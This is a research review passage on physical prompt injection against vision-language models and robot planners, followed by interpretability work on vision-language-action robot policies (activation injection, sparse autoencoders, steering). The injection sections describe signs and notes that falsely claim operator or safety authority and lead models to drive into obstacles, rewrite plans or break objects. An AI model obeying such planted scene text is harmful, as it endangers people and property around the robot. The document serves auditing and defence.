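| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign at the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 42.1% |

The figures are averages. The highest success rate the paper reports for aerial tracking is 95.5%. On images not used to design the signs, GPT-4o's rates hardly changed, while InternVL's rate in aerial tracking fell from 92.5% to 66.5%.

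The same word can fail or succeed depending on how it looks. The driving system still braked for pedestrians when shown a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when the same word appeared in slightly different colours. Wording mattered more than appearance overall. In the landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen words succeeded 72.8% of the time with adjusted colours and 25.5% in plain black and white, while poorly chosen words succeeded only 6.3% of the time even with adjusted colours. An auditor who tries one sign in one colour and sees no effect has therefore learned very little. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked, so testing only in English isn't enough.

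Other groups have found the same weakness with different attacks. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assumed an attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask. Across ten VLMs, they report success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation and over 80% on a ground vehicle, including under changes in distance and lighting. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, placed harmful instructions on surfaces such as walls in simulated scenes, which affected all six VLMs they tested. The attack still succeeded 52% and 65% of the time against two existing defences.

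### Misperceiving a label or obeying it

These failures can start in the encoder or in the language model. The encoder may mistake a label for an object, as when CLIP classifies an apple labeled "iPod" as an iPod. Or the encoder may represent the scene and the words correctly, but the language model follows the words as an instruction.

The robot car is an example of the second fault. In its explanation, GPT-4o mentioned the vehicle ahead, quoted the sign on it correctly and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It then recommended moving forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. The police car is a less obvious example. It looks like the case of the apple and the iPod, but the model explained that the car had "Police Santa Cruz" written on it. The model read the words correctly and then accepted them as evidence. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached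 its answer, but in both cases the encoder must have passed on the correct words for the model to quote them.

A vision encoder only produces vectors, and whether a written command counts as an instruction depends on what the language model does with them. Researchers sometimes blur this distinction. For example, Ling and colleagues describe attacks of this type as causing the vision encoder to treat text as instructions.

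Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tried to measure separately whether a model notices a printed note and whether it obeys it. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note, and asked three VLMs to plan how a robot arm should put a fruit in the blue basket. Twenty notes were written to change the plan, and a control note read "Have a nice day!" Testing each model on every note with three table layouts, three versions of the command and ten repetitions gave 5,670 trials. The models returned written plans, which were not run on a robot arm.

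| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation mentions the note | 35.1% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
| Attack succeeds when it does | 76.7% | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| Attack succeeds overall | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Overall, told to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Overall, with a second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Overall, with text masked in the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

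The third row is the product of the first two (for GPT-4o, 0.351 × 0.767 = 0.269) because 99.9% of the successful attacks came with an explanation that mentioned the note. Gemini mentioned the notes more often than GPT-4o but followed them less often when it mentioned them, so the two models had similar values in the third row.

The first row is a count of keywords in a brief explanation, which Samarakoon and colleagues interpret as attention to text in the scene. But a model can read a note, disregard it and leave it out of the explanation. The first row may therefore underestimate how often the models read the notes, and the second may overestimate how often they obeyed the notes they read.

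Notes with generic labels such as "Final collection point" never worked, while notes that claimed the authority of an operator or a safety rule succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. More detailed commands didn't protect the models. When the command spelled out the sorting rule, the overall attack success rate on Gemini rose from 21.3% to 41.2%, partly because notes that rewrote the rule now had a rule to replace. The neutral note never changed the plan in the attackers' favour, so the presence of text alone doesn't explain the attacks' success.

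Qwen3-VL's 5% shouldn't reassure anyone who plans to use it, because resistance to twenty fixed notes evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to an attacker who keeps trying. In Li and colleagues' tests, instructions refined by repeated trials succeeded 75% of the time against Qwen3-VL and 59% of the time against GPT-4o. However, the tasks differed, and the two studies may not have used the same size of Qwen3-VL.

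### Obedience without an encoder

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a simulation in which a language model, GPT-4o-mini, controls household robots. Instead of showing the robots a sign, the researchers added its words directly to the list of things a robot had observed, so the vision encoder couldn't be at fault if the robot followed them.

The robot's task was to put food in the fridge, and the attacker wanted it to break a mug and an egg. A plain instruction achieved 20% of this goal on average, while a false notice that the two items were contaminated achieved 70%. Longer sequences were harder to induce. Across the same three kinds of message, the robot completed an average of 63% of the two breakages but 15% of a four-step sequence that ended with a knife in a closed microwave. Each average comes from only a few runs. The rates are also upper estimates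 for signs in a real kitchen, because real text recognition would introduce errors that this set-up avoids.

The notice could also affect robots that hadn't received it. In a team of two, adding it to the first robot's observations led the second robot to attempt harmful actions in all five runs, but adding it to the second robot's observations never affected the first. In three of the five runs that targeted the first robot, the team broke things and still put all the food away, so a monitor that checked only whether the team had finished its job would have missed the attack.

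Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the one-way spread to the order of the prompt. The first robot's observations come first, so they argue that the model chooses that robot's action before it reads a notice given to the second. But the model chooses both robots' actions in a single call, after it has received the whole prompt. Their data fit better with the explanation that the model tends to give the extra job to a later robot. When both robots received the notice, the second averaged 7.2 harmful actions and the first 2.4. Using a separate call for each robot reduced the spread but did not eliminate the vulnerability.

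### Telling the two faults apart

An auditor can adapt this design to a real product. Take a scene in which a written sign changes what the robot does, and run three further tests:

1. Ask the model to describe the objects and copy out the words. If it copies the sign correctly and names the objects correctly, the encoder probably isn't the problem.

2. Cover the sign and type its words into the prompt, marked as text found in the scene. If the robot still follows them, the language model obeys such text however it arrives.

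3. Train a simple classifier to recognise the object from its own patch vectors, and apply it with and without the sign. If the classifier fails only when the sign is there, the sign has damaged the encoder's representation of the object.

The third test is needed because a wrong object name doesn't prove that the encoder failed. A VLM that calls the apple an iPod may have received good vectors for both the apple and the note, but relied on the note.

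Stopping the behaviour by removing the text also isn't enough to locate the fault. Samarakoon and colleagues' masking stopped every attack, but it would have done so for either fault, because a model can't follow words it never receives. Similarly, if an auditor switches off text features in the encoder and the robot then behaves well, the test shows that the attack depends on reading, but the reading may have worked as intended.

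### What a repair to the encoder can reach

The defences that Hufe and colleagues and others built for CLIP address the first fault by stopping a written word from pulling the embedding towards the wrong object. They can block a written command only by making it unreadable, which also blocks useful text. Samarakoon and colleagues give the same warning about masking, which did no harm in their sorting task but could prevent a robot from reading shelf signs or medicine labels. Agents that work from screenshots depend on reading even more, since most buttons, menus and messages are text, and an encoder that couldn't read would be useless to them. The success rates above come from cameras and simulated scenes and don't carry over to these agents.

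Even for the first fault, a repair may not reach the vectors that the language model uses. Dyslexify and the later method that Liu and colleagues tested on CLIP act only on the CLS token, so the patch tokens can change only in later layers, where they attend to the altered CLS token. A repair to CLIP's last layer would have no effect on LLaVA, because LLaVA takes its vectors from the layer before.

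Liu and colleagues tested an encoder repair inside complete VLMs by switching off the chosen heads for every token. Their tests used misleading text in multiple-choice questions, not commands to an agent. Samarakoon and colleagues tested commands, but all three of their defences work outside the encoder. There seems to be no published test of a head-level repair against written commands to a robot or a screenshot agent. A useful test would report separately how often the agent misidentifies objects, how often it follows the written commands and how well it still reads legitimate signs, since a single success rate would mix all three.

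The more promising repairs for the second fault limit what written text may change. A designer could allow a sign to make the hospital robot stop but never to make it move or override a person's instruction. This rule would have prevented the robot car from driving into the obstacle, but it would also leave the robot easy to disable. In Nagaraja and colleagues' kitchen, a robot shown a false message that the fridge was leaking neither did its job nor carried out the attacker's alternative in nine of ten runs. Li and colleagues report that misleading text lowered the rate of successful plans for legitimate tasks by 57% for GPT-4o and 77% for Qwen3-VL. A delivery robot that stops needlessly is usually safer than one that drives on, but stopping can also do harm if the robot is carrying urgent medicine.

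## Inspecting what a robot policy takes from its cameras

A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs only movement commands, with no written plan or reasons for an auditor to read. To learn what information it uses from its cameras, an auditor has to change something in front of the cameras or inside the network and watch what the robot does next.

Many VLAs have three parts. In π0.5, a widely studied model from Physical Intelligence, a vision encoder turns the camera images into patch tokens. The language backbone, from Google's PaliGemma, processes these tokens together with the instruction. An 18-layer "action expert" uses the backbone's vectors at every layer to produce the next 50 movements at once. Each movement is described by seven numbers, three for shifting the gripper, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing it. A fault in any of the three parts can send the gripper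 to the wrong place.

### How an inspection runs

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, inspected five VLAs and ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions, in more than 420,000 runs. They begin with a VLA that put a can of alphabet soup in a basket on command, but put it on the floor when they moved the basket five centimetres to the left. They wanted to know whether such a policy finds the object it can see or repeats a movement learned for one position.

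Their inspection combines five steps:

1. Run the policy on a task it can do, and save its activations at every time step along with the gripper's path.
2. Change the instruction but not the scene. The new instruction can be empty, name another object or begin with "don't".
3. Put activations saved during one task into the network while it performs another (activation injection).
4. Train a dictionary on the saved activations, then switch features off or scale them in new runs.
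5. Judge each change by what the robot then does.

The last step needs more than a success rate. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) also measured how far a robot moves objects it should leave alone. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the policies π0.5 and Cosmos had similar success rates, 96.6% and 98.0%, but these objects moved about 40 times as far in π0.5's runs as in Cosmos's.

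### Injecting one task into another

Suppose a policy has done task A, and the auditor has saved its activations. The robot now faces scene B with the instruction for task B. At every time step t and for each chosen layer l, the auditor overwrites the live activations with the saved ones:

H(B, l, t) ← H(A, l, t)

In π0.5, Grant and colleagues did this at the last two layers of the action expert, for all 50 action tokens. They reasoned that if the activations represented a task, such as "pick up the cup", the robot should perform that task in the scene in view. If the activations represented a path, the robot should retrace A's path regardless of what was on the table. π0.5 followed A's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed the task in front of it in 2.6%.

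To decide whose path a robot is following, they compare its movement with the movements from ordinary runs of A and B:

Δ(t) = cos(injected movement, A's movement) − cos(injected movement, B's movement)

A positive Δ means that the movement is closer to A's. The override rate is the share of cases that favour A, excluding near-ties where Δ lies between −0.05 and 0.05. For example, cosines of 0.90 and 0.20 give a Δ of 0.70, which counts for A, while cosines of 0.52 and 0.50 give a Δ of 0.02, which is excluded.

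Leaving out ties makes a large difference for some models:

| Model | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties | Success at the task in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (by gripper velocity) | 0% |

For X-VLA, 60% of the time steps were ties, so its 99.8% covers only the other 40%. GR00T's two figures come from different measures, and on the stricter one the robot hardly followed A. SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two experiments. Injection into its action expert gave 78.6%, with the robot reaching for the wrong places, and injection into its language backbone gave 25.6%, with the robot mostly stalling. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its expert alternates between taking input from the backbone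 and processing its own tokens. ACT scored 0% only because the injection left its output bit-for-bit identical, so it can't serve as a control for this experiment.

Other controls worked better. Injecting random vectors of the same length into the same layers of π0.5 gave an override rate of 45.5% in 200 episodes, about what chance would produce. Blending in A's activations redirected 4 of 35 episodes at quarter strength and 34 of 35 at half strength. So the robot is responding to the content of the injected activations, not just falling back on some familiar movement when disturbed.

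But the override rate can be high without the robot retracing A's path in order. When Grant and colleagues shuffled A's saved time steps before injecting them, the rate was still 87% on one version of π0.5 and 70% to 83% on three others. Compared over the whole episode, the gripper's path was closer to A's in 87% of 338 episodes, but in only 46% of those from long tasks.

### Why the replay was nearly certain

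The place of the injection explains much of π0.5's result. Its action expert starts from random noise and refines it into movements over ten rounds. Once someone has overwritten the expert's last two layers for every action token, almost nothing that the cameras see can still reach the output. Grant and colleagues work this out in an appendix:

final movement = A's movement + (new noise − A's noise)

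When they reused A's noise as well, the network reproduced A's movement exactly.

The experiment shows that the policy's last layers hold a finished movement plan, which is unsurprising so close to the output. It can't show whether the policy made that plan by looking for the object or by recalling a position, because even a policy that located every object perfectly would output A's plan if someone overwrote its last layers with A's.

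The test on a real arm has the same limit. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, using a UR10e industrial arm. They injected the plan for stacking blocks while asking the arm to put a toy in a bowl, and the reverse. The arm carried out the injected task in all 26 runs when that task was stacking blocks, and in 18 of 26 when it was moving the soft toy, which the arm often failed to grip. It never did so in 49 runs without injection. They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 runs with injection, the gripper went to the recorded position, closed once and released there. If another block was there, the arm picked it up.

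Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to places in the workspace. The 50 runs support this for the injected plan. But without injection, the same policy reached for the object in its new place, so on this arm and over this distance it evidently used its cameras to find the object.

### Evidence from undisturbed runs

Runs without injection are better evidence that policies depend on familiar positions. Grant and colleagues cite LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO that moves the objects. π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38% on it, and two older VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, failed every task. In their own runs of one task, π0.5 failed on all 25 starting layouts in one consecutive block but succeeded on 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring blocks. When they changed the object's name in the instruction but not the scene,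 they found no significant difference in where the gripper ended up.

The results with changed instructions add to this. The table shows success rates with the correct instruction and with an empty one. In the first group of tasks, the robot moves a different object each time. In the second, several goals are possible in the same scene.

| Model | Different objects: correct, empty | Several goals in one scene: correct, empty |
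|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100%, 96% | 98%, 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93%, 70% | 97%, 0% |
| X-VLA | 100%, 60% | 94%, 10% |
| π0.5 | 91%, 32% | 93%, 6% |
| SmolVLA | 89%, 0% | not reported |

For SmolVLA and π0.5, Grant and colleagues go too far in reading this as a sign that language matters only when the scene leaves the task open. Without an instruction, SmolVLA lost all of its performance and π0.5 lost most. The warning is still serious, because when told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. An auditor of a hospital delivery robot should test each instruction in scenes that would also suit a different one, and should include instructions that use "don't" and "stop".

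It is less clear which part of the network causes the dependence on position. Grant and colleagues attribute it to the action pathway. They mention that Huang and colleagues saw a fine-tuned π0.5 fail in the same way on a real robot and blamed the vision encoder, which Huang's group thinks had drifted during the extra training. Grant and colleagues reply that simple classifiers can still read the relevant information from the network with over 99% accuracy. But those classifiers recognise the kind of instruction. An encoder could preserve that information and still get the basket's position wrong by five centimetres, so the result does not rule out the encoder as the cause.

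It is also unclear whether the "position" the policy uses is an object's coordinates in the workspace or its place relative to the rest of the scene. Shifting the whole simulated world at once would distinguish the two, but Grant and colleagues didn't try it.

The amount of training data may matter too. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* that fine-tuning on small datasets produces more features that memorise particular episodes, while larger datasets favour general features. Grant and colleagues cut π0.5's fine-tuning data from 1,693 episodes to 168 and found the same override rate of 54 in 54. But overwriting the last layers makes that result nearly certain for any competent policy, so it is very weak evidence against Swann and colleagues' finding.

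An auditor can avoid much of this uncertainty by varying where objects are placed in the test. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) asked a robot to approach either red or yellow chips and varied which colour was in which position. A robot that repeated one learned path would then fail about half the time.

### Dictionaries that stop the robot working

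Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a policy's activations to find out which features it uses. A good reconstruction score does not reliably predict whether the robot will still work when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations.

Grant and colleagues trained one set of SAEs on the average of π0.5's 50 action tokens and wrote the reconstruction back to all 50 positions. These SAEs explained more than 95% of the variance, but success on LIBERO fell from 89.9% without an SAE to 3.3% with one. The 50 tokens represent successive movements, so giving them all the same vector removes the distinction between approaching an object, gripping it and letting go. SAEs that processed each token separately kept success at 81.3%, so averaging caused most of the drop.

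The effect of averaging varies between models. It also cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 80% with separate tokens to 7%, made no difference to SmolVLA, and raised X-VLA's success rate from 51% to 80%. In these runs, the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation. When Grant and colleagues instead kept the original and added only the SAE's edit, averaging no longer stopped three of the models from working. They have no such result for π0.5.

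SAE sparsity affected how often the policy succeeded, an effect that the usual measures might not reveal. Across two layers of π0.5 and all four groups of LIBERO tasks, the policy succeeded in 45% of runs with SAEs that had 32 active features per token, and in 85% with SAEs that had 128. Without an SAE, it succeeded in about 88%.

The original OpenVLA was more fragile still. It picks each of the seven numbers in a movement from 256 possible values, one after another. Suppose two neighbouring values score 5.00 and 4.98. A tiny reconstruction error can swap them, and the wrong choice then affects the numbers that follow and the next camera image. Grant and colleagues found that inserting an SAE gave zero success at every layer except the last. Jin and colleagues got almost the same result with SAEs of their own:

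| Place of the SAE | Variance explained | Success with the SAE | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 99.5% | 34.8% | 68.0% |
| π0.5, eight places | 95.9% to 99.7% | 95.8% to 97.8% | 96.4% to 96.8% |

The failed runs typically ended with the robot standing almost still. Its view then stopped changing, so it had no new information to get it moving again. π0.5 outputs continuous values, and small errors shift these only slightly.

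It is therefore essential to test a robot policy with the SAE in place and no feature changed, a check that is also useful for LLaVA. If the robot fails this check, an experiment that replaces activations with the SAE's reconstruction will mostly measure the damage done by the SAE. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem in their feature edits by keeping the SAE's error in the activation, as Stevens and colleagues do.

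### Steering speed, height and choice of object

Several groups have gone on to change a robot's behaviour through its internal features. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did it without a dictionary. They opened the feed-forward blocks of the language backbone, where each neuron i adds a fixed vector w(i) with a strength f(i):

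block output = Σ f(i) w(i)

Each w(i) makes some words more likely than others, so the researchers could find neurons associated with "fast", "slow" or "up" and set their strengths to a fixed value. In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved 28% further on average with "fast" neurons than with "slow" ones. On a real UR5 arm running π0-FAST, a relative of π0, steering with "low" and "slow" neurons had an effect, but steering with "high" and "fast" neurons gave results much like no intervention. The speed test was also indirect, because the arm carried out only the unsteered movements while the researchers recorded what the steered network would have done.

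Jin and colleagues looked for features linked to events such as gripping and releasing. They found the turning points in the gripper's path, grouped similar ones, and ranked SAE features by how sharply their activity changed at those moments. In OpenVLA's last layer, switching off a single top-ranked feature lowered success from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while switching off random features made no difference. The ranking worked less well in π0.5. Switching off single features had little effect in its backbone, but in its action expert, switching off almost any highly ranked feature brought success close to zero, whether or not the ranking used events. Switching off features chosen for one task harmed other tasks about as much, so these features probably serve manipulation in general.

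Scaling a feature gave finer control than switching it off. In each of two simulated tasks, multiplying one action-expert feature by 1.5 made π0.5 lift a bowl higher, by 6.1 cm in one and 7.2 cm in the other, and all 50 runs succeeded. But one of the two features came from a random sample, so the result gives little support to the event ranking. On a real robot, suppressing features in the expert's last layer more strongly left the gripper further from the chips it should have approached. Jin and colleagues kept the changes small because a badly chosen strength can make a real arm lurch.

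A robot's choice of object is closer to what a vision audit needs. According to Grant and colleagues, Swann and colleagues used SAE features to steer which object π0.5 picked on a real robot when the instruction was empty. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues steer features that they read out with linear methods instead of an SAE. Grant and colleagues report that this changed both π0.5's grip and the object it chose. In their own experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words and added a single direction in an early layer of π0.5's backbone. The robot then completed the intended task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 6 for a random direction and 139 for the real instruction.

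*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) questions whether a single direction is the right unit for such work. A gripper's position has three coordinates, and an ordinary SAE may split it into many features that each cover one region. The paper's dictionaries give each feature g a small block of directions instead:

x̂ = Σ z(g) D(g)

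In the main experiments, z(g) holds three numbers and D(g) holds three directions. The length of z(g) shows how strongly the feature is present, and the three numbers show which variant it is, such as where the gripper is. The researchers asked a robot to put one object in a basket and edited features on the noun in the instruction so that the robot would take a different one. Across 60 runs with randomised positions, the robot finished the redirected task in 93.3% of runs with block features and 75.0% with SAE features.

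They also edited image tokens inside the backbone to change where the policy perceives each object. The ordinary SAE did better here, reproducing 97.3% of the effect of swapping in the real activations, against 84.6% for the blocks, though it needed 36 features instead of 20. These figures describe only the first predicted movements. In a full run the objects move across the image, so the edit would have to follow them.

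In the paper's other experiment, the researchers used a block feature in π0.5 that fired when a grasp had failed and the robot was correcting it. With it they found the moments in the training data that teach such corrections, about 1.4% of the total, and trained a new model that did not learn from them. When they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp, the new model took 12.9 seconds to reopen it instead of 3.1, according to the paper's table (the text gives 14.3 instead of 1.9). It still succeeded in all 20 ordinary runs. This matters for safety because a robot can lose much of its ability to recover from mistakes while its success rate stays perfect.

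### The encoder remains mostly closed

The table lists where each study intervened or looked.

| Study | Part of the policy opened | What the study tested |
|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues | language backbone | speed and lift height |
| Jin and colleagues | language backbone, action expert | task success, lift height, approach to a target |
| Swann and colleagues | language backbone | choice of object |
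| Grant and colleagues | language backbone, action expert | path, goal, task success |
| *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* | language backbone, including its image tokens | choice of object, perceived position |
| Mai and colleagues | visual, predictive and action vectors | whether features memorise, react or predict |

None of the first five studies trained its dictionary on the vision encoder's activations. Mai and colleagues come closest. They trained SAEs on "current visual latents", the last or nearly last vectors of each policy's visual stream, which may not be the encoder's own output. They used the features to compare kinds of policy, not to find which visual cues a robot depends on.

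*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) studies a small policy that uses patch tokens from DINOv2 and discards the CLS and register tokens. The paper freezes the visual representation and trains a probe to predict the robot's next movements from it. Such a probe can show that the representation contains enough information to act on, but not whether that information comes from the object itself or from a mark on the table that was always beside it.

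To see what the cameras contributed, an auditor has to take the encoder's output before the backbone combines it with the instruction. Image tokens inside the backbone can't replace that output, because the backbone also uses them to store other information. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* describes a feature in π0.5 that tracks the gripper's position and fires mainly on image tokens near the robot's base that the model doesn't otherwise need. In X-VLA, Grant and colleagues found that the instruction spreads into the image tokens, so a "cup" feature on one of them could come from the word "cup".

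Apparently no published study has changed features in a VLA's vision encoder and then let the robot run. Two experiments would help to fill this gap, and the first could also test Huang and colleagues' explanation. In the first, the auditor of a delivery robot that reaches for a medicine tray would photograph the tray in many positions, including some that never occurred in training. The auditor would then use a probe to try to recover the tray's position from the encoder's patch vectors, once with the encoder as it was before robot training and once with the current encoder. If the probe recovers the position only from the original encoder, robot training has probably damaged the encoder. If the probe recovers it from the current encoder but the gripper still goes to where the tray was in training, the fault is more likely in a later part of the policy.

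In the second experiment, the auditor would inject patch vectors at the start of the network, swapping only those around the tray's old and new positions, because replacing every vector would be the same as showing the robot another photograph. If the gripper follows the swapped patches, the policy uses the position information they carry. Unlike with an injection into the last two layers, the backbone and the action expert still process the swapped vectors, so the result isn't guaranteed in advance. If the gripper ignores the swap, attention may have already copied the tray's position to other patches. The swap also has to agree across cameras, since many arms have one on the wrist and one or two elsewhere, and the robot has never encountered a scene where the tray moves in one view but not in another.
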